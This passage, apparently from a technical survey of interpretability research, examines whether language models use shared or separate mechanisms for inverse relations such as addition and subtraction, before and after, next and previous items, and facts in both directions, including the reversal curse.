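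If the model subtracted by replacing digits and running its addition circuit, a carry and a missing borrow would be the same signal, and the cosine should be close to 1. The low cosine is evidence against that method. The model could still use another mirrored mechanism, such as one where a rotation turns the carry direction into the borrow direction. But a rotation exists between any two directions, so finding one would not be evidence of such a mechanism.

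The close match between the two kinds of subtraction is perhaps more relevant to converses. The problems 425 − 127 and 127 − 425 differ only in the order of the numbers. The model reads the borrow in nearly the same way in both, even though it needs different digits and a different sign.

The switch between operations is also more complicated than the +1 or −1 in the toy model of a shared mechanism. Quirke and colleagues looked for a single direction that would make the model add on subtraction questions, but none changed any answers. When they patched the whole state that selects the operation, the model wrote the correct digit for addition 96% of the time. The last stage can therefore produce answers for both operations, but the signal that selects the operation is spread over many dimensions. These results come from one model trained with one random seed, which fixes the model's starting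 weights.

### The nodes missing from the subtraction map

The researchers mapped each model by ablating one node at a time and recording which answers changed. To check whether the map was complete, they kept only the mapped nodes and replaced the output of every other node with its average. In the six-digit mixed model, the mapped nodes preserved 0.89 of the original accuracy on addition, but only about 0.5 on subtraction with a positive answer and 0.37 on subtraction with a negative one. In an eight-digit model, the corresponding figures were 0.92, 0.19 and 0.66. The reduced models still wrote the correct sign every time, so they selected the right operation but got individual digits wrong.

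Most of the missing nodes were attention heads in the last layer, at the positions where the model writes the affected digits. In the six-digit model, three heads deliver the same borrow, and the stage that receives it changes its output only when its input crosses a threshold. Suppose each head contributes 1 and the threshold is 1.5. Removing all three heads leaves 0, and the borrow disappears. But removing one leaves 2, which is still above the threshold, so the answer stays the same. A search that removes one node at a time would therefore miss all three heads.

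Patching confirmed this. Patching the group of heads with a state carrying the opposite borrow changed the digit every time, whereas patching any one head did almost nothing. Restoring about ten missing nodes to the map raised the preserved accuracy on subtraction to at least 0.94, while adding random nodes made little difference until there were about 80 of them.

Restoring missing heads also repaired the eight-digit map, but a single head supplies most of the borrow in that model, so redundancy among the heads is a less complete explanation there. Testing only addition would have made the maps of both models look nearly complete, so auditing a model in only one direction can be misleading.

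### Shared heads in pretrained models

Models trained only on arithmetic may not be a good guide to whether addition and subtraction share components in large language models. The arithmetic models have about 10 million parameters and few layers, and the tests of the map used one seed per model. Quirke and colleagues themselves point out that large models use different arithmetic circuits. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, researchers at Anthropic found one path that estimates a sum and another that finds its last digit.

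*Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) identifies the attention heads that matter for arithmetic by patching states from sentences such as "42 nothing 34" into "42 plus 34". In LLaMA2-7B, fewer than 5% of the 1,024 heads had much effect. The important heads were almost the same for addition and subtraction, though the sizes of their effects differed.

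However, many of these heads are not specific to addition and subtraction. They mostly attend to the numbers or the operation symbol, and several also matter for multiplication and division. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with powers, such as 3 to the power of 2, four of the five important heads they found were ones they had already highlighted for basic arithmetic. A model has to read the numbers for any operation, so sharing these heads is weak evidence of a special link between inverses.

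*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) provides a better comparison because it reports the damage to all four operations. Yu and Ananiadou set one head at a time to zero in Llama-7B and recorded the model's accuracy on two-digit problems.

| Head set to zero | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
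| None | 96.8% | 94.4% | 56.6% | 51.4% |
| Layer 17, head 22 | 42.9% | 72.3% | 50.5% | 48.2% |
| Layer 14, head 19 | 92.5% | 93.2% | 51.3% | 13.8% |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 91.6% | 79.1% | 56.9% | 47.1% |

Head 22 in layer 17 matters far more for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division, which is evidence that the two inverses share more than what is common to all arithmetic. The link does not extend to every head, since removing head 1 in layer 16 lowers the score by 15 points on subtraction but only 5 on addition. Multiplication and division, also inverses, show no such link in the table, where head 19 in layer 14 is crucial for division but has little effect on multiplication. Yu and Ananiadou found that head 22 works by activating later MLP neurons that promote the correct answer.

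Those later neurons may differ between the operations. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) ranked the MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B by how well they distinguish different pairs of digits in a column. In each layer, they compared the top 100 for addition with the top 100 for subtraction. On average, the lists shared 19% of their neurons for the units digit, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds, and the researchers called the circuits "largely distinct".

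The overlap is larger than it sounds, because each layer has 14,336 MLP neurons and two random lists of 100 would share less than 1%. Some of the figures probably understate it. In layer 15, the lists for the tens digit share two neurons at both the top 50 and the top 1,000. Two random lists of 1,000 would share about 70, so at least one of the lists labelled as 1,000 neurons was probably much shorter. Baeumel and colleagues also ranked the neurons using problems without carries or borrows, so the comparison does not cover the signals that were nearly at right angles in the small models.

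Addition and subtraction may share more once the model has found the answer. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, trained probes on all four operations together and found that the probes could read the answer along common directions in three Llama 3 models. This suggests that 3 + 5 and 9 − 1 lead to a similar representation of 8. The sharing would not be specific to inverses, though, because 2 × 4 would lead to a similar representation too. The evidence also comes only from probes.

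A stronger test could build on the main experiment by Naganna and colleagues. They compared problems written as equations, as computer code and in words, and found MLP neurons that matter in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied those neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They copied activity only between formats of the same operation. A new experiment could copy it from a subtraction problem into an addition problem with a different answer, and from a multiplication problem as a control. This would show whether addition and subtraction have more in common than arithmetic operations generally do.

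### When the answer is negative

Pretrained models can add very well and still get many subtractions wrong. Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, tested eight models without instruction tuning. Qwen3-8B got almost 100% of additions right but only about 57% of subtractions. Nearly all the models did well when the answer was positive, but most failed almost completely when it was negative. Baeumel and colleagues had found that Llama 3 8B was 100% accurate on both operations, but they used only subtractions with positive answers. Jobanputra and colleagues found that the same model was right only 8% of the time when the answer was negative.

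The usual mistake was to leave out the minus sign. OLMo-2-32B got the digits right on 97% of these questions but the full answer right on 14%. When Quirke and colleagues reduced the small mixed models to their mapped nodes, the models instead got the sign right and some digits wrong.

Jobanputra and colleagues trained probes on the last layer of three models, which predicted with more than 99% accuracy whether the answer should be negative. The models encoded the information they needed, as they did when comparing numbers in different notations, but their output often did not reflect it. Instruction-tuned versions of the eight models scored between 88% and 100% on the same questions. The low scores before tuning are therefore poor evidence that a model has no working mechanism for subtraction, or that its mechanism is separate from the one for addition.

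## Before and after, and other relations stated in the prompt

Sometimes the prompt states the relation. If it contains the sentence "Alice loves Bob", a model needs no earlier knowledge of either person to answer "Whom does Alice love?" or the reverse question, "Who loves Bob?". The sentence occurs only once, but the model could still store each direction separately.

Because the model processes "Alice" before it reaches "Bob", it can form the link between them only at "Bob" or later, whichever question follows.

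### How a model finds a stated fact

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models short lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and asked what one person eats. A model might search for the sentence that contains the name in the question, or it might first work out that the question is about the second fact and then read that fact. To tell these apart, Zhou measured how the state at the last token of the prompt changes when the question switches from Alice to Bob, and averaged the change over many lists.

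The average change was similar to the change in lists with new names, with a cosine of 0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.88 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B. When Zhou put Bob's sentence first, the change pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction. The state therefore mainly reflects a fact's place in the list, which Zhou calls its fact address.

The count goes up with each fact, not each name. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In lists like this, the state was closer to the address of the fact than to the address for the name's position in at least 96% of cases in all three models.

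Zhou then tested whether the models use these addresses. If they do, then in a list of four facts, shifting a model's state by the average change from the first fact to the second should make it answer a question about the first person with the second person's food. Across all pairs of positions, these edits produced the predicted answer in 84% of cases in Qwen, 54% in Gemma and 36% in Llama, while random changes of the same size almost never did. When Zhou replaced the whole state with one from a different list, the models usually answered with the food at the matching position in their own list (81%, 72% and 51%), so the state held the position of the fact and not yet the answer.

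Earlier work on binding, the way a model keeps track of which items belong together, found similar position signals at the items themselves. According to Zhou, Prakash and colleagues found that models tag items by order and later use the tags to retrieve them. Zhou also reports that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found these signals become unreliable in the middle of long lists, where other mechanisms take over, including one based on the words themselves. The results for short lists may therefore not extend to long documents.

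### Two questions about one fact

One of Zhou's experiments compared a question with its reverse. Each prompt used one of five verbs to state three facts about six people, such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David. Emma loves Frank." The questions asked for either the person who loves or the person who is loved. Zhou calls the positions of these two people in the sentence "argument slots".

If both questions reach the same fact, changing the slot while keeping the address should switch the model from answering one question to answering the other. Zhou averaged the change in state from one slot to the other and added this average to the state in new lists, without changing the question. For the question "Whom does Alice love?", the predicted answer becomes "Alice", which is already in the question and would not otherwise be a sensible answer.

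| Change added to the state | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| To another fact, same slot | 82% | 49% | 22% |
| To the other slot, same fact | 52% | 65% | 34% |
| To another fact and the other slot | 79% | 54% | 34% |

Each figure is the share of cases in which the model gave the predicted name. With random changes, the model did so in at most 1.7% of cases.

These results could also occur if the models kept a separate set of records for each direction, each with its own addresses. Zhou provides better evidence by comparing two descriptions of the states. The first used a separate average for each of the six combinations of fact and slot, and explained 82%, 65% and 70% of the variation between questions in the three models. The second, simpler description added one vector for the fact to one for the slot, and explained 77%, 58% and 63%. If each direction had its own unrelated addresses,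 the simpler description would lose about half of the variation between facts. It lost only five to seven percentage points in total, which suggests that both directions use largely the same addresses.

This is close to a shared mechanism, with the slot vector as the switch. The switch is not specific to one relation, since the changes to the slot vector were similar across verbs, with average cosines of 0.77 to 0.88. A model that can reverse "loves" in a prompt can therefore probably reverse "trusts" or "pays" in the same way. The later components that fetch the name could still differ between a relation and its inverse, because Zhou edited only the state that selects what to fetch.

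The questions also used the same verb in both directions, so they did not test a pair of converse words. Given "Dana is Bram's parent", the question "Whose parent is Dana?" only requires the model to retrieve the name in the other slot, Bram. "Who is Dana's child?" has the same answer, but reaching it also depends on "child" being the converse of "parent". An experimenter could copy the state from the "child" question into a "parent" question about a different list. If the model then named the person in the child's slot of the corresponding fact, the converse word would have led to the same kind of address as the original word.

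### When events happened

A model can't reliably tell which of two events came first from the order in which a sentence mentions them. "The concert was before the dinner" and "The dinner was after the concert" describe the same order of events, but the second sentence mentions the dinner first. A model that treated the first event mentioned as the earlier one would get every "after" sentence of this form wrong.

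When a prompt presents material in order, models can track that order to some extent. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) put the whole of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* into the prompts of two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and asked each model which of two 50-word passages from the novel had come first. Accuracy rose with the distance between the passages and reached at least 70% for those far apart. It stayed about the same when the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, so the models were not relying mainly on the plot.

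In each model, one attention head attended to the original passage and retrieved a value that tracked how far into the text that passage was. The value lay along a single direction in the head's output. Removing that direction while the model read the two passages lowered accuracy by 10 to 15%, to near chance. Strengthening it by a factor of 1.75 in the smaller model raised accuracy by up to 9%.

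A model could answer both "before" and "after" questions using a time value for each passage, just as it could answer "less than" and "greater than" questions using a size for each number. But Pink and colleagues asked whether segment A appeared before segment B. They swapped which passage was A and which was B, which reverses the answer without changing the word "before".

Primus and Widmer (2026) tested both "before" and "after" in *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*. They played recordings of two sounds to three audio language models and asked whether one sound occurred before or after the other. To find where the models link a sound to its time, they copied internal states between runs on two recordings that had the sounds in opposite orders. In the middle layers, copying only the states at the sounds' names in the question had a large effect on the answer.

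At those names, the models represent time as a position on a curve that runs from early to late in the recording. The vectors for the two ends point in largely opposite directions (cosines of about −0.7), so the position works roughly like a number that goes from negative to positive. When Primus and Widmer moved a sound's state towards the late end, the models became more likely to answer "after", and moving it towards the early end made "before" more likely. Among answers that originally disagreed with the direction of the edit, 82% flipped in AF-Next, 84% in MOSS-Audio and 71% in Qwen3-Omni. Answers that already agreed stayed the same 99.5% of the time.

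The same representation of time therefore affects both answers. But the model always chose between the two words in the question, so anything that made "after" more likely would tend to make "before" less likely. A stricter test would use two yes-or-no questions, "Does the bark occur before the bell?" and "Does the bark occur after the bell?". Moving the bark later should push the first answer towards "no" and the second towards "yes". If it did both, the model would be using one time signal and interpreting it according to the relation word.

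The same edits to the time signal did not reliably change the models' estimates of when a sound began, in seconds, and the researchers concluded that precise timing probably relies on a different mechanism. So two questions about time can draw on different representations even when neither is the converse of the other.

### From Monday to Tuesday, and back

"The day after" and "the day before" are strict inverses, but most of what researchers know about how models handle them is about "the day after".

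In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) identified successor heads directly from models' weights. They passed a token such as "Monday" through a model's first MLP layer and then one attention head, and checked which day the output favoured. A head counted as a successor head if it favoured the correct next item for more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

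Successor heads work on many sequences because the model's representation of an item's position is partly separate from its representation of the sequence. For example, "2", "32", "February" and "second" share a feature for positions whose last digit is 2. In Pythia-1.4B, removing the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the successor head favour "eighth".

Edits in the other direction usually failed. When Gould and colleagues tried to change the last digit of 35 from 5 to 3, the head favoured a number in the forties over one in the thirties. Successor heads generally favour items after the correct one over items before it, and the researchers describe a clear "bias against decrementation". The digit features have no such bias, so it must come from other information the head uses.

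This makes it unlikely that a successor head could work in both directions with only a change of sign. Reversing the sign of its output would tend to favour earlier items in general, not necessarily the one immediately before. A mirrored mechanism would need another component to undo what the successor head does. Gould and colleagues do not describe a predecessor head, and nobody appears to have reported one since.

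That is weak evidence that models have no such component, because the forward mechanism is not always a single head. In GPT-2 small, *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) identifies a head with a high successor score, but the next item appears in the output only after the following MLP layer, which seems to do most of the computation. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models with about a billion active parameters that continue sequences correctly 76% to 81% of the time. In OLMo and OLMoE, the leading candidate heads attend mainly to the current item, as successor heads should. In Pythia 1B, the leading candidate gives 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the current one. A search for a predecessor mechanism could therefore miss it by looking only for the reverse of a standard successor head.

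Function vectors, which make a model perform a task when an experimenter adds them to its internal state, provide some evidence about the backward direction. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) derives one vector for "next item" and another for "previous item" from example pairs. Adding either vector to GPT-J, an older open model, produced the corresponding behaviour. When given ten examples, the models tested were usually more accurate on "next" than on "previous".

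If one vector makes the model give the next item and another makes it give the previous item, they could activate one mechanism in two different settings or two unrelated mechanisms. Negating the "next" vector would be a simple first test. If the model then gave the previous item, the two directions would differ mainly by sign. If it only stopped giving the next item, the experimenter could compare which later components each vector activates.

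### Four months before July

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined the forward direction in more detail, using longer steps such as six months after August. It found that Llama-3.1-8B takes these steps by adding ordinary numbers, not by rotation as in the clock-face example at the start. The model represents months, weekdays and hours as points on circles, so rotation would have been a natural way to move forwards and backwards.

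To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February. The researchers confirmed this by copying states between tasks. A state from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" when copied into a question about months, and a state from the August question made it write 14 when copied into a plain sum. The method could distinguish 3 from 15, although both stand for March.

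Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, do much of the addition for all these tasks. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other MLP neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%.

Feucht and colleagues excluded questions such as "What month is 4 months before July?", so their experiments do not show whether the model uses those neurons to count backwards. The model could subtract (7 − 4 = 3) or add eight months (7 + 8 = 15), and both give March. Copying the state into a plain sum should show which number the model computed. An answer of 15 would mean the model had turned the backward question into a forward one and reused its addition mechanism. An answer of 3 would suggest subtraction, which in a related Llama model shares only some of its neurons with addition.

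Questions that go back past January would be an even better test. Four months before February is October, which the model could compute as 2 − 4 = −2 or as 2 + 8 = 10. Llama 3 8B is bad at writing negative answers, so these questions might be especially hard if it subtracts. It already has similar trouble with forward questions. For steps of up to one full cycle, its accuracy was 82% for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours, and most errors occurred when the answer wrapped around to the start of the cycle.

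### Scores in both directions

Benchmarks can cover many more relations than studies of internal mechanisms, but they measure only the models' answers. *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early benchmark, ConvRe, built from 17 relations and 1,240 facts. The models did worse on converse relations than on normal ones, larger models often did worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 scored well below chance.

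ConvRe gave a familiar phrase the opposite meaning rather than just asking a question in reverse. For example, it stated that "(x, has part, y)" means that y has a part called x. A model had to follow this definition instead of the usual one. Qi and colleagues suggested that larger models failed because they relied more heavily on patterns from training. A model could handle "has part" and "is part of" well and still fail this test.

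Efeoglu and Paschke used more natural material, 5,457 sentences from the FewRel and TekGen datasets that each link two things. They asked five small open models to name the relation between the two things, choosing from the correct relation, its converse and an unrelated one. They asked about each pair in both directions, from the item the dataset labels the head to the one it labels the tail, and from tail to head. The scores below are macro-F1, which weights rare and common relations equally, for questions that didn't define the relations.

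| Model | FewRel, head to tail | FewRel, tail to head | TekGen, head to tail | TekGen, tail to head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7% | 67.3% | 21.1% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 27.6% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 36.6% | 47.7% | 38.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 2.7% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.3% | 2.0% | 7.5% | 5.9% |

Some of the gaps between directions are large, but they change with the dataset and the prompt. Flan-T5 XL does better from tail to head on FewRel and from head to tail on TekGen. Qwen2.5-7B has almost no gap on FewRel because it fails in both directions, but adding definitions of the relations to the prompt, without changing the model's weights, raised its scores to 24.9% and 69.6%, a gap of about 45 points.

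The results for individual pairs of relations suggest one reason. On TekGen, the average score over all models and pairs was 56.4% in one direction and 54.6% in the other, but the typical gap within a pair was 43 points. Large gaps in opposite directions cancelled out in the averages. A model that ignores the order of the names and always prefers "father" to "child" will be right every time in one direction and wrong every time in the other. A preference for one word could therefore produce the gap even if the model isn't working out the direction at all.

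The answer key may also contribute. In one printed example, about Niels Bohr and his son Aage, the expected answer for the relation from Aage to Niels is "child". That fits the ordinary reading that Aage is Niels's child. But the supplied definition of "child" is that the subject has the object as a child, which would make Niels the child of Aage. By the definitions, the right answer is "father". A model that follows the definitions consistently would get both directions of this example wrong, and a model that switches between the two readings could do well in only one direction.

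For "before" and "after", the order in which a sentence mentions the events also matters. In *Burn After Reading*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) showed models a sequence of images and asked whether a sentence about two events was true. The five best models averaged 63.8% on sentences with "before" and 59.6% on sentences with "after", where guessing would give 50%. They also did better with "then" (61.0%) than with "earlier" (56.7%). A true sentence with "before" or "then" mentions the events in the order they happened, while one with "after" or "earlier" reverses that order. Song and colleagues suggested that the models, like people, do better when the two orders match. The models also tended to answer "true", which for "after" produced a 15-point gap in accuracy between true and false sentences, much larger than the 4.2-point gap between "before" and "after".

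Even without these complications, a single mechanism can produce unequal scores. Suppose that a model compares the times of two events correctly 90% of the time and uses the same comparison for both words. If it always reads the result correctly for "before", it scores 90%. If it reads the result the wrong way round 20% of the time for "after", it is right when both steps succeed or both fail:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

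That is a gap of 16 points with only one comparison.

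## Facts learned in one direction: the reversal curse

When a prompt states a fact, a model can use that sentence to answer questions in either direction. If the model only learned the fact in training, it has to answer from its weights, and how well it does depends heavily on the order in which the training text mentioned the two items.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *The Reversal Curse* and summed it up as a failure to get from "A is B" to "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this shorthand can mislead, because swapping the two items doesn't always give a valid statement. For example, "Ann is tall" doesn't imply "Tall is Ann". In a proper test, the model learns that a relation holds from A to B, then is given B and asked for A in words that the original fact supports.

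### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues controlled what GPT-3 had seen by using GPT-4 to make up celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning they trained it further, on a small set of sentences about these people. The name always came before the description for 30 of the people, and always after it for another 30. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. A third group of 30 facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences can be reversed.

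The largest version of GPT-3 gave these results on new wordings:

| Order in training | Forward query | Reverse query |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, since a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

A model that scores zero could still have learned a weak link that makes the correct name slightly more likely without making it the top answer. Berglund and colleagues checked for this by comparing the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, each fine-tuned three times, and found no significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the random name was slightly more likely on average. Each run had only 30 facts, so the comparison could have missed a very small effect.

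None of the changes tested, including a larger dataset, different training settings and a switch to Llama-7B, made the model generalise to the reverse direction. Order also mattered when the facts were written as instructions. Llama models trained on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer" later gave the right answer more than 80% of the time, but those trained on instructions that put the answer before the question did so less than 7% of the time.

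### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts that GPT-4 already knew. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it was right for 33% of the pairs, even though only one of ten attempts had to be correct. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

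The two percentages are not directly comparable because the researchers asked the second question only about pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the first direction. On those pairs, GPT-4 scored 100% in the first direction and 33% in the second.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented celebrities. Berglund and colleagues did not know what GPT-4's training text contained, so they had to assume that it usually mentioned the famous child first. GPT-4 may also have withheld some answers because it was trained to protect people's privacy, although Llama models without such training showed the same pattern. Some answers marked wrong could also have been true, because a celebrity's mother may have several children.

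### Understanding "son" and starting from the son

GPT-4 could have failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son for two reasons. It might not have connected "son" with "mother", or it might have connected the words but been unable to retrieve his name from hers. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They use "inverse" for any converse relation, including father and son.

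They trained small models of the GPT-2 type from scratch on text about invented families. For most families, the text stated each relation both ways, as in "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", so the models could learn how the words correspond. For 500 other families, it gave only one of the two statements. The questions about these families varied the relation word and the order of the names separately. For the fact "A is the father of B", they were of four kinds:

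| Question | Relation word | Order of the names | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | Original | As in training | B |
| Who is the son of A? | Converse | As in training | B |
| Who is the father of B? | Original | Reversed | A |
| B is the son of whom? | Converse | Reversed | A |

With suitable training, the models were right more than 95% of the time on questions like "Who is the son of A?", although no training text had called B the son of A. On "Who is the father of B?", which uses the same word as the training text, the best accuracy was about 50%. Reversing the order of the names lowered accuracy whichever word the question used. The same happened with symmetric relations such as "friend", where the same word applies in both directions.

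The models had therefore learned what the converse word means, but they could not get from the second name to the first. They could do so when the fact was in the prompt. Models trained on 10,000 families correctly completed "A is the father of B. B is the son of" for new people 95% of the time, though some of that success may come from simple matching because the prompt contains so few names.

It is less clear why the models answered reversed questions correctly as often as they did, given that GPT-3 scored zero. The text also mentioned each person's job, and the researchers shuffled the sentences in each paragraph, so B's name could sometimes come before A's. That may have taught the models some links in the other direction. For jobs, the text used both orders, and the gap almost vanished. The gap was also nearly absent in a diffusion model, which does not produce text from left to right.

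Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested a few family relations in text built from templates, and did not test the effect of order in models pretrained on ordinary text. Within those limits, the models used the same stored link from A to B for both "father" and "son". This is a form of sharing between a relation and its converse, but it did not give the models a link from B to A.

### One-way entries

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda commented that he found the reversal curse unsurprising. In his account, a fact like the name of Tom Cruise's mother is an entry in a lookup table that works in only one direction. An early attention head copies "Tom" to the position of "Cruise". An MLP neuron responds when the current token is "Cruise" and the previous one is "Tom", and promotes "Mary" as the next word. It also adds "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" to the model's internal state, and later attention heads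 move them to the positions where they are needed.

To get from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Tom Cruise, the model would need a different neuron, with input weights that detect her name and output weights that promote his. Training on the first direction strengthens the first neuron but does nothing to create the second, which corresponds to a missing entry in the toy table of separate mechanisms. Nanda was reasoning from how transformers generally work and had not traced this fact through a model. However, Berglund and colleagues cite earlier work in which editing a stored fact changed the model's answers in only one direction, as this account predicts.

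Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, showed mathematically how training produces this asymmetry. Their simplest model reads one name and predicts the next. In its most basic form, it has a grid with a score for every ordered pair of names. It raises e to the power of each score in the current name's row, then divides each result by the sum of the results to get the probability of each possible next name.

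Suppose there are four names, Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee, and all the scores start at 0. Each name then has a 25% probability of following any other. Training on "Ann, Ben" adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, which is −log P(Ben | Ann). The rule for one step of training is to raise the correct name's score by the step size times one minus its current probability, and to lower each other score in that row by the step size times its own probability. With a step size of 4, Ben's score in Ann's row rises by 4 × 0.75 to 3, and the other three fall to −1. The new probability is

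P(Ben | Ann) = e³ ÷ (e³ + 3e⁻¹) ≈ 95%.

The probability of Ann given Ben depends only on Ben's row. Nothing in that row affects the loss, so training leaves it alone.

| | Ann → Ben | Ben → Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 0 | 0 |
| Score after one step | 3 | 0 |
| Probability before training | 25% | 25% |
| Probability after one step | 95% | 25% |

Real models represent names as vectors that share the same weights, rather than giving each pair its own cell, so some of the change could also affect the reverse direction. Suppose Ann's vector is x and Ben's is y, both of length 1, and the forward score is xᵀΘy, where Θ is the model's weight matrix. The part of the update that raises Ben's score adds a multiple of xyᵀ to Θ. This raises the reverse score, yᵀΘx, by (x·y)² times as much as the forward score, or 1% as much if the cosine between the vectors is 0.1. Random vectors with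 many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so almost none of the change carries over to the reverse direction.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved that neither this model nor a simplified one-layer transformer learns the reverse direction, even after training on other pairs in both orders. They then trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. It learned the training set almost perfectly, but on the missing direction of the 60 pairs it did no better than guessing uniformly at random, and the scores linking those pairs in that direction were close to zero.

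Even in a one-layer model, though, the asymmetry depends on what else is in the training data. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added training sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is related to whom. They analysed a model that stores its grid of scores as the product of two matrices. Training such a model favours the grid with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be low when the rows resemble one another.

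A version with only Ann and Ben shows why the extra sentences matter. For a two-by-two grid, the square of the nuclear norm is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. Suppose that training requires a score of 1 for Ann → Ben, and call the untrained score for Ben → Ann z. If the other two scores are 0, the squared norm is

1 + z² + 2|z|,

which is smallest when z is 0, so the reverse link does not form. If the new sentences also require a score of 1 for Ann → Ann and Ben → Ben, the squared norm becomes

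3 + z² + 2|1 − z|,

which is smallest when z is 1. The simplest grid that fits the data now contains the reverse link.

The full proof by Ma and colleagues also assumes that the vectors for a relation and its inverse, such as "husband" and "wife", are exact opposites, so it presupposes part of the connection. In practice, similar sentences raised a pretrained billion-parameter model's accuracy on reverse questions from near zero to 50%. The lookup-table account seems right about what training on a single fact does, but that doesn't mean a transformer could never learn the reverse link without seeing it.

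### One person, two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the reversal curse comes from how a model represents the people in a fact. They first replaced the name of each person or thing with a single symbol that had its own vector, and used relations that were strict inverses. The training data gave both directions of every fact for one group of items, and only one randomly chosen direction for another group.

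Ordinary transformers learned to reverse these facts. Their mean reciprocal rank on the missing directions was between 0.81 and 0.98. A score of 1 means the right answer always ranked first, and 0.5 is the score if it always ranked second. But when Wang and Sun gave each item a two-part name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

The success without names seems to conflict with the 24-layer transformer's failure, because that model also used one symbol for each item, but the training data differed. Wang and Sun used at least 2,500 items in the group with both directions, and six pairs of relations. Most items in the other group would therefore have come first in some facts and second in others. In the experiment by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, an item from a one-way pair was always first or always second, so the model never had to predict anything from B. No experiment has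 shown which of these differences matters.

According to Wang and Sun, models have trouble reversing facts about named people because they represent the same person in two ways. When "Mary Stone" appears in the input, the lower layers combine the two words into a representation of her. When the model is about to output "Mary Stone", the upper layers form a representation suited to producing those words. Ordinary training doesn't force the two to match. Training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" therefore links the input representation of Tom to the output representation of Mary. The question "Who is Mary Stone's husband?" starts from the input representation of Mary, which may have no connection to the stored fact. Wang and Sun call this an instance of the binding problem, the question of how a brain or network joins separate pieces of information about one thing.

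Learning about one person also disturbs what the model has learned about others. Suppose two names activate the neurons of an MLP layer in patterns α and β. When training changes the layer's output weights, the correction for the first person moves that person's representation in proportion to ‖α‖², and the correction for the second person moves it in proportion to α·β. If α·β is a fifth of ‖α‖², the second person's correction affects the first person's representation a fifth as strongly as the first person's own correction does. Interference is especially likely between people with similar names.

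Wang and Sun then built models to remove each problem. To make the two representations match, they used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). This model predicts the vector that its own lower layers produce for the input "Mary Stone", rather than the words themselves. It could reverse many of the facts, but it did worse with more layers and when more people shared a first name or surname. When 20 people shared each part of a name, some of the deeper models reversed almost none of them.

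They reduced the interference with a memory layer, which gives each name something close to its own entry. Adding this layer greatly improved the JEPA model's results, while widening the ordinary layers to use about as many parameters helped only a little. A standard transformer with the memory layer but without JEPA still failed. In this setting, the mismatch between the two representations was the main obstacle, and interference mattered once the mismatch was gone.

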